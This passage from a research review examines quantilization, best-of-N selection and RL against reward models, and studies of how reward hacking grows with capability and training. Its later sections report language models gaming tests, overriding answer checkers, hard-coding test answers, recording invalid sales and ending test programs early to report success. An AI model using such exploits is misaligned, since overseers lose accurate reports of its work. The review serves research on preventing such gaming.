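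*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. When the imitator is uncertain whether the person would take an action, it gives that action a low probability, and with the remaining probability it asks for human help. The paper proves that a KL constraint relative to a sufficiently pessimistic imitator is at least as strong as one relative to the real person's behavior. In unfamiliar situations, however, the system may have too few approved actions to act without help. A pessimistic imitator should also help quantilizers, because a cap relative to an imitator that never overestimates the person's probabilities is also a cap relative to the person.

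The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer would turn into a maximizer, as Stuart Armstrong feared satisficers would. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer is often a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If people would seldom do it, a quantilizer will seldom do it either. But according to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds another agent. Both points can be true, since programmers often write software that maximizes something, and a quantilizer that imitates them might well build a maximizer as an ordinary part of its work. Gillen tentatively proposes penalizing plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer normally would.

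### When imitation or maximization is better

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops the assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful. It defines a "robust reward problem", in which the true reward of an action is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. The designers also have demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. These must be adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something but will usually still do it when demonstrating the task.

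Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed true reward, and the answer depends on which implicit rewards are possible:

| Possible implicit rewards | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a limit, losses don't | Quantilization |
| Losses have a limit, benefits don't | Maximization or imitation, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a limit | Imitation |

When benefits have no limit, the demonstrations can look adequate because a few enormous benefits offset losses everywhere else. A quantilizer discards the lower-scoring demonstrations, which may include all of those benefits, so every remaining action could carry the largest possible loss. If that loss is limited, a maximizer has a better guarantee than a quantilizer, because it risks the same loss and gets a higher explicit reward. An imitator keeps the benefits and losses in their original proportions.

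If losses have no limit either, any departure from the demonstrations could be disastrous. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, for an average of zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only harmful actions and loses 1,000 each time. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

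Carey also criticizes methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. These methods often choose a single action. If that action is very rare in the demonstrations, its density ratio and the possible loss are both enormous. Taylor's guarantee therefore depends on choosing at random.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments, in each of which he gave the agent a proxy in place of the true reward:

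- **Mountain Car:** a car has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as soon as possible. The proxy is how far to the right the car is at each moment. An RL agent parked on the hill without finishing.
- **Hopper:** a simulated robot should stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward, which goes with better performance among human players. An RL agent leaned forward and fell over.
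- **Video Pinball:** the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is the score minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers. An RL agent trapped it there.

The demonstrations were 901 Mountain Car runs that Carey played himself, 3,835 Hopper runs by him and a student volunteer, and 380 Video Pinball games from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, q. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although his description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with RL agents trained on the proxy.

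In all three environments, the RL agents earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than the RL agents. But quantilization clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q were not much better than imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the RL baseline but mostly not of imitation.

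The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only environment where the guarantee applies, because its hidden effect can only be a penalty, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, reducing q didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and imitated them imperfectly. The amount of data may explain much of the mismatch, since the top 1 percent is about 38 runs in Hopper but only about four games in Video Pinball.

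These experiments are only weak evidence for quantilization itself. The imitator avoided most of the gaming without access to the proxy, so most of the advantage over RL came from copying people. To show that partial selection is worthwhile, a quantilizer has to beat both the imitator and the maximizer, and it did so in one of the three environments.

### Repeated choices

An agent that makes many decisions in a row can quantilize each one separately, but the cap then applies to each decision and not to the whole sequence. Suppose a system writes a program one character at a time and can make any character up to ten times as likely as before. A particular 20-character program may then be 10²⁰ times as likely as before. If the harm comes from the complete program, as it would with a computer virus, the guarantee for single characters offers almost no protection.

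If the cost of each decision doesn't depend on the others, the guarantee carries over to the total expected cost, which is at most 1/q times the base distribution's over the same number of decisions. For example, the ten exploits expected in 1,000 choices at q = 0.01 are 100 times the 0.1 expected from the base distribution.

Quantilizing whole plans instead restores the cap for any kind of harm, but the gain per decision is then tiny. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 independent decisions and its score is the average percentile of those decisions. An ordinary plan averages 50, and the top 1 percent of plans average only about 52, whereas quantilizing each decision would give 99.5. Quantilizing whole plans also doesn't remove the exploits. If each exploit adds more to the score than anything else can, the top 1 percent of plans contain about 1.5 exploits each. That is far fewer than the ten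 that result from quantilizing each decision, but practically every such plan has at least one.

Gillen suggests generating a plan step by step, taking the probabilities at each step from a quantilizer over whole plans. This makes planning easier without assuming that costs are independent. One reader doubted that this solves the problem, because it requires exact probabilities for each step given the earlier ones, and real systems will mostly have only approximations.

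Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 extension applies to an agent that moves among a finite number of states and knows how its actions lead from one state to another. The agent receives an unknown penalty for being in particular states, however it got there. The extension therefore limits the ratio of how often the agent is in each state to how often a trusted reference policy would be, with later steps counting for less. To do this, the agent maximizes its expected reward minus a constant times the largest of these ratios.

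Kosoy proved that, if the weight of future steps falls by a constant factor per step, a quantilizer has a best policy that depends only on the current state. Computing one takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. Unlike a maximizer's policy, a quantilizer's policy may have to choose actions at random. The method works well when harm depends on which state the agent ends up in. It misses harm that depends on a sequence of actions, as with the computer virus, unless the states record the history, which enormously increases their number.

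*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposed an earlier agent that randomizes only once. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. In corrupt states, the observed reward is wrong. If 100 good states and 10 corrupt ones pass the threshold, the agent ends up in a corrupt state about 9 percent of the time, whereas a maximizer always does if a corrupt state has the highest observed reward. The paper proves that the loss per step is close to zero when a small fraction of states are corrupt.

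### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer with limited output

One critic argued in 2021 that a q-quantilizer is effectively a perfect maximizer that must describe its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 7 bits at q = 0.01 and about 20 bits at q = one in a million. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their outputs and were not satisfied with the idea, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

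The argument has two halves. First, suppose options are computer programs whose bits the base distribution picks at random. Any strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q set to about 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best such strategy. Second, suppose a fixed rule generates a long list of random strategies. One of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes only about n bits, so the maximizer can match the quantilizer. Both halves hold up to a constant number of extra bits.

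But this equivalence concerns performance on the goal, whereas quantilizers are meant to reduce hidden cost. A maximizer with limited output always picks the best strategy it can describe, even if that is an exploit. The first half also depends on a base distribution that favors short programs. If the base distribution is human behavior, a harmful program may be short even though people would almost never write it. The second half supports quantilization in one respect, because choosing the best of 2ⁿ randomly generated strategies is best-of-N, which has Taylor's guarantee if the strategies come from a trusted distribution.

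The objection does apply to quantilizers with a very small q or a base distribution that nobody has reason to trust. At q = one in a million, the guarantee allows up to a million times the hidden harm expected from the base distribution, and the selection amounts to about 20 bits, which may be enough to describe something dangerous.

### Whether to discard the top options too

One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, which would exclude the highest-scoring actions. This could help if exploits tend to score highest, but another commenter replied that it wouldn't help much in practice, because most situations would have bad actions in the lower band too.

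In the example with one exploit in 10,000 options, discarding the top 0.1 percent and sampling from the rest of the top 1 percent removes the exploit and barely lowers the proxy score. But if the exploit is at the 99.5th percentile instead, the chance of choosing it rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, because fewer options share the probability. A designer who doesn't know where the exploits are should therefore keep the top options, as the optimality theorem implies.

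Designers often know something more. Under Gillen's assumptions, the best distribution is sometimes an ordinary quantilizer and sometimes, when estimates of true value are too noisy at the top, one that excludes the top-scoring options. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, gives an example in which the size of the error varies randomly between options, and options with scores fairly close to zero have a much higher expected true value than the top scorers.

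An agent with accurate beliefs about the errors, however, has no reason to choose at random. The same report points out that such an agent should calculate the expected true value of each option, given its score, and take the best one. But these calculations can be very sensitive to the initial assumptions about the errors. If those are wrong, the agent is again maximizing a flawed proxy. Quantilization requires much weaker knowledge, only a limit on the average hidden cost.

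Excluding the very best options may also make little difference when options vary in many independent ways. The report models options as points in a space with many dimensions, with a uniform base distribution and a score that falls with the square of the distance from the best point. With 1,000 dimensions, more than 99 percent of the options a quantilizer keeps fall short of the best score by at least 99 percent of the largest shortfall it allows. The quantilizer therefore almost never picks one of the very best options, even without a cutoff. The report cautions that real actions may not resemble points in such a space.

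### Tests on language models

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought it shouldn't be hard to build a quantilizer from a language model, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. Still, there are few relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026, and the closest ones test softer versions of best-of-N, not Taylor's rule itself.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method that limits reward hacking by adjusting the strength of selection instead of selecting as strongly as the number of samples allows. They applied it to several kinds of selection, including one of their own that approximates the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. With HedgeTune, these methods did significantly better than standard best-of-N and needed little extra computation.

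*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N, which makes higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen but doesn't always choose the top one. The models tested control robots using images and written instructions. A verifier scored 75 candidate actions for safety and progress on the task. The researchers tried four degrees of softness and ordinary best-of-N on 60 cases, with ten repetitions. Favoring high scores too strongly led to choosing actions the verifier had overrated, while favoring them too weakly ignored useful information. No single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of verifier error, and the paper calls the benefit "a modest mitigation".

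## Best-of-N selection and RL against the same reward model

Researchers can test whether the kind of optimizer matters by giving two optimizers the same proxy and tracking the true value each one reaches. They have done this mostly with reward models, which are language models with an extra output that gives an answer a single score. Developers fit reward models to people's preferences between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher about 95 percent.

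Asking people to judge the answers at every level of optimization would be very expensive, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of the true objective. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels. The optimizer uses only the proxy's scores, and the gold model then scores the result. This avoids the expense of repeated human judgments, but it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

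### The curves for best-of-N and RL

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty.

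They plotted the gain in gold score, R, against the square root of the KL divergence, d. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R = d · (α − β·d)

RL: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They doubt that the RL formula holds very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

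The formulas also show when further optimization erases each method's gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the best-of-N gold score peaks at 2 nats, for example, it returns to zero at 8 nats. The RL curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

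Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold score started higher and improved less with a 6-billion-parameter policy than with the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The true score rises and then falls at a lower KL divergence with best-of-N than with RL. RL uses far more KL divergence to get the same result because each update starts from an already altered policy, and some changes, such as switching from one harmless turn of phrase to another, affect neither the reward model's score nor the true score. For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

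At equal proxy scores, the curves for RL and best-of-N looked much more alike. RL at first had a lower gold score than best-of-N for the same proxy score, but it later peaked at a higher one. Matching the methods on KL divergence therefore makes RL look like the milder optimizer, while matching them on proxy score doesn't show either to be clearly milder.

Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping earlier would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

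### What later studies confirmed and revised

The RL formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true value. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the overoptimization.

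Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The proof assumes a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true values. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the upper limit on the gain would stop rising at about 7 nats with 600 comparisons and about 13 nats with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data would raise the highest value of that limit by less than 40 percent.

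Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely as M grew from 600 to 300,000, and curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

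The theory explains why the gain is limited but not why the true value falls after the peak. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. If the comparisons give no information about an answer, it gets an average score, so harder selection can't lower the expected true value. For the true value to fall, the proxy must score some answers higher than the evidence supports.

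*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which such errors make best-of-N lose at least a constant times ε√N, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, until the loss reaches a fixed ceiling. A made-up example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.05. The reward model could then be perfect except for one answer in a hundred, which it overrates by 0.5. Best-of-100 draws at least one such answer 63 percent of the time. If the overrated answer narrowly beats a better one each time, the loss is about 0.5 in those cases and about 0.32 on average. With best-of-4, the loss is greatest when the model overrates about a third of answers, but the same typical error then limits the overrating to about 0.09 and the average loss to about 0.07.

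### Tuning the strength of selection

If true value peaks at some strength of selection, developers can try to find the peak and stop there. HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this. It relies on average true value changing direction at most once as selection gets stricter, which holds under the condition described earlier. For best-of-N it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the model's answers, and score each with both the proxy and a trusted measure of true value, such as a stronger but slower reward model.
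2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest.
3. For a candidate value of N, multiply each answer's true value by N·u^(N−1), which is the density of best-of-N at that rank, and by 1/N + log u, which is the relative rate at which that density changes as N increases.
4. Average the results. This gives the slope of average true value as N increases.
5. Search for the N at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

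At N = 10, for example, the factor 1/N + log u is positive for answers above roughly the 90th percentile and negative for the rest. The slope therefore depends on whether the answers that gain probability are better than those that lose it.

Suppose that an answer of rank u has a true value of u − u¹⁰⁰. The true value rises almost in step with the proxy until about the 95th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The average true value under best-of-N is N/(N+1) − N/(N+100). It is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.82 for best-of-10, returns to 0.49 for best-of-100 and falls to 0.09 for best-of-1,000. HedgeTune would choose N = 10.

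Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples for each prompt to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. HedgeTune can tune μ the same way it tunes N.

A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, an existing reward model as the gold standard, and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When gaming occurred, choosing N well in best-of-N, or μ in Best-of-Poisson, stopped selection at the peak gold score. When a proxy always conflicted with the gold model, it was best not to select at all.

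HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs some measurements of true value. It also can't account for exploits missing from its sample. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers probably won't be among 10,000 calibration answers, but best-of-1,000 will draw it for about one prompt in a hundred.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposed a way to weaken selection without drawing fewer samples. Each of the N answers gets a weight of e^(λ × score), and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best one wins 25 percent of the time at λ = 0, 64 percent at λ = 1 and 95 percent at λ = 3. (Papers differ on notation, and in the original one a smaller λ means stricter selection.)

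If scores have an upper limit, soft best-of-N has a property that ordinary best-of-N lacks. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ log [N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λR))]

With R = 1 and λ = 2, this stays below 2 nats for any N, whereas ordinary best-of-1,000 reaches about 5.9. The expression inside the logarithm also caps the density ratio. An answer is most likely to be selected when it scores R and all the others score 0, and even then it becomes at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as before. Drawing more samples makes the selection more accurate without making it much stricter.

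HedgeTune can also choose λ. With N fixed, the slope of average true value with respect to λ is the covariance between true value and proxy rank among the answers the system currently selects. So raising λ helps if higher-ranked answers in that group still tend to be better, and lowering it helps if they tend to be worse.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true value except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. When this reversal covered the top 5 percent of answers, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onward. In the test with trained proxies, tuned soft best-of-N reached the same peak as the other tuned methods, so its advantage was only over best-of-N with too many samples.

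Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts from a safety dataset, using a language model to judge true value. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. If the reward model has no errors, their theory favors ordinary best-of-N, because the randomness that smoothing adds then only lowers true value.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

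Another approach is to lower the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge, then pick the highest-scoring answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by penalizing unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's predictions are worse for answers unlike those it was trained on. Before selection, the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's reward score.

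They tested this on three sets of reasoning problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, counting a correct answer as success. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
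| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the decline in all three, even on problems unlike those used to train it. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so the penalty offset only part of the harm from using the reward model.

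In one GSM8K example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and methodical, but it was wrong and ignored the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favoring answers in the usual format. The penalty would not filter out a wrong answer that looks familiar, because it measures only how unusual an answer is.

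How well the penalty works also depends on the network's size and the features it predicts. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features more accurately but mostly gave worse final results, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent.

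### Which exploits each limit allows

All the methods so far, apart from the unfamiliarity penalty, limit how far selection moves from the base distribution. They differ in what they limit. RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence, while best-of-N caps the density ratio at N, much as a quantilizer caps it at 1/q. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence, and they derive that recommendation from a guarantee:

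true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base behavior, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and both gains are in standard deviations. When the right-hand side is positive, the optimized system must do better than the base behavior.

The correlation needed for the guarantee rises quickly with N. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-N is at most N²/(2N − 1) − 1, which is about 7.3 at N = 16 and 499 at N = 1,000. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the guarantee rules out harm from best-of-4 when the correlation is above 0.42, from best-of-16 when it is above 0.76, and from best-of-1,000 when it is above 0.99. Selection may still help at lower correlations, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

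Limits on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and density ratio allow an optimizer to produce exploits at very different rates. The next table sets each limit to the value that best-of-16 can reach and gives the highest exploit rate possible under that limit alone.

| Exploit's share of ordinary answers | KL limit of 1.84 nats | Chi-squared limit of 7.26 | Density-ratio limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
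| 1 in a million | 17% | 0.27% | 0.0016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 78% | 64% | 80% |

A KL limit gives little protection against rare exploits, as with the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. A cap on the density ratio is by far the strictest limit on them, and the chi-squared limit falls in between. None of the three helps much with an exploit that already appears in one of every twenty ordinary answers. Developers have to address common exploits by improving the proxy or the base model.

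The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence has mattered less in practice than the table suggests. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the base model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, KL gave 16.81 and chi-squared gave 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, though the chi-squared results varied less. The "best setting" was the one with the highest true reward, which developers can't normally observe.

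In tasks with many steps, it made a larger difference whether the penalty applied to single actions or to the situations they led to. In one simulated task, the policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the base policy in each action by giving slightly less insulin every time, while the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual actions gave a true reward of about −73,000 with KL and −75,000 with chi-squared, no better than the base policy's −72,600. Penalizing unusual combinations of situation and action gave about −49,000 with KL and −48,000 with chi-squared.

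This second kind of penalty is harder to apply, because no simple formula gives the divergence between the situations two policies encounter. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training another network to tell the two policies' experiences apart. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they will differ for language-model agents that take many steps.

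### Whether best-of-N is milder in itself

Best-of-N is considered a gentle optimizer mostly because it is used with few samples. Gao and colleagues found that, per nat of KL divergence, it raised and then lowered the gold score faster than RL did. At the same proxy score, the two methods affected the gold score about equally. Even modest selection can be harmful if the reward model is bad enough. On BigBench-Hard, best-of-512 cut accuracy from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent, at a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats.

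Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-N with an idealized form of KL-penalized RL on the same pool of answers, which removes most other differences between the methods. The idealized version reweights the answers by e^(strength × score), as soft best-of-N does with a very large N. The two methods' peaks followed the same curve as preference data grew. This suggests that the selection rule matters little when both methods choose from the same answers. Actual RL training may behave differently because, unlike the idealized version, it can produce answers outside the pool.

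Best-of-N caps the density ratio, which gives it one built-in advantage over RL. Without such a cap, RL can sample an exploit once, reinforce it, and then sample and reinforce it more often until the exploit dominates. The advantage of best-of-N shrinks as N grows, because its cap rises in proportion to N.

RL also changes what the model can produce afterward. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The model's chance of solving a competition problem in one attempt rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1 to 51.6 percent. Training had made some rare but correct solutions almost impossible to sample. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who discovers that the reward model is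 faulty can replace it and select again from the same range of answers. After RL, the developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

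## How gaming changes as RL agents become more capable and train longer

The best-of-N and RL experiments varied how strongly each method optimized but kept the underlying model much the same. An agent can also become more capable through a larger network, finer control over its actions or better sensors, and any of these might help it find exploits that a weaker agent would miss.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of how gaming changes as RL agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments, in which an RL policy controlled a few cars in highway traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Another four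 measured something different, such as average speed instead of commute time. The last monitored speed only near the point where cars merge.

They mainly varied network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a particular size. When the proxy was average speed, small networks merged the car onto the highway and only larger ones learned to block the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic test, so a designer who extrapolated from the small networks would have had little warning of the change.

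Pan and colleagues then checked three other kinds of capability, each in one environment.

| What increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of control | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Testing for infections | Epidemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

The traffic experiment is the most direct test of coarse control. Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step while keeping network size constant. If the step were 0.5, for example, an agent that chose an acceleration of 0.2 would get zero. Agents with coarser control earned about as much proxy reward as those with finer control, but more true reward. A higher proxy score therefore can't explain why the agents with finer control earned less true reward.

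Rounding restricts the search by removing every policy that needs precise accelerations. The optimizer still selects just as strictly, because the same RL method maximized the same proxy at every level of precision. The result is therefore evidence for limiting what an agent can do, not for weakening selection, and it comes from one proxy in one simulator.

The count of five out of nine also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward, and the insulin and epidemic cases are less clear examples of gaming than the traffic cases. In the insulin task, the proxy penalized the patient's health risk and the true reward penalized expected cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Many patients would prefer that treatment. In the epidemic task, the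 larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward only because that reward included the political cost of acting before the public saw signs of infection.

Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward as well as the proxy. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

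### Hacking rates before and after RL

Language models allow a similar comparison, because developers often release versions of a model from before and after RL. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four such pairs in eight settings. In one setting, a coding problem included a test that expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass every test only by writing incorrect code. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

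In all four pairs, the model with RL training for reasoning gamed more often, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the RL training involved code. But they note that some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them, so part of the increase comes from greater ability.

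*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could override the code that checked their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4 percent to 41 percent, though some of that increase may come from fine-tuning on example answers before RL. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after RL. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded the answers to visible tests, which is a different exploit from the one in training, so RL had strengthened something more general than a single exploit.

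Training a model to have good values before RL may not prevent specification gaming. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b received "character training" and then RL on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The model still learned to hack, including on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

### Pressure, exploration and knowledge of the grader

Longer training could raise the hacking rate because it applies more pressure, which makes the agent use known exploits more often, and gives the agent more chances to discover new ones. A model that knows more about how graders work may also try exploits that blind trial and error would almost never produce.

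Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected the largest dataset on the first two. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, in 325 RL runs with 33 training recipes. Each environment had a loophole. For each run they recorded the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the loophole.

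A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. For the same starting model, the onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. It also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe.

Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier, as one would expect if exploration matters, because RL can't reinforce a hack until the model samples one. If a model uses a loophole in 1 percent of its answers, a group of 16 answers contains at least one hack 15 percent of the time, and a group of 64 does 47 percent of the time. But a larger group also makes each update more accurate, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration.

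Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to runs with the smaller model and used it to predict when hacking would typically begin in the larger one, with an error of about 11 percent. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by about 24 percent, which indicates how much the onset depends on chance. They also used the simulator to search for a better order of problems. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, while the best orders allowed almost twice as much training before hacking began. Reordering problems delays hacking but doesn't remove the loophole, and it requires a detector that recognizes the hack.

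Poor exploration can also keep an agent stuck in an exploit. In the text version of the boat race, for example, trained models never sampled full laps. That study reused the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In another of these environments, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present but always lowers the hidden score. Before RL, the Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom on both measures. The better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop its training early. The larger model achieved more of the true objective, but the gap between its two scores was about the same.

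Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, looked at knowledge of the grader. They trained four open models with GRPO on hard programming problems. The grader ran the model's code inside an ordinary testing program, which left three openings:

- The code could end the program early and report success.
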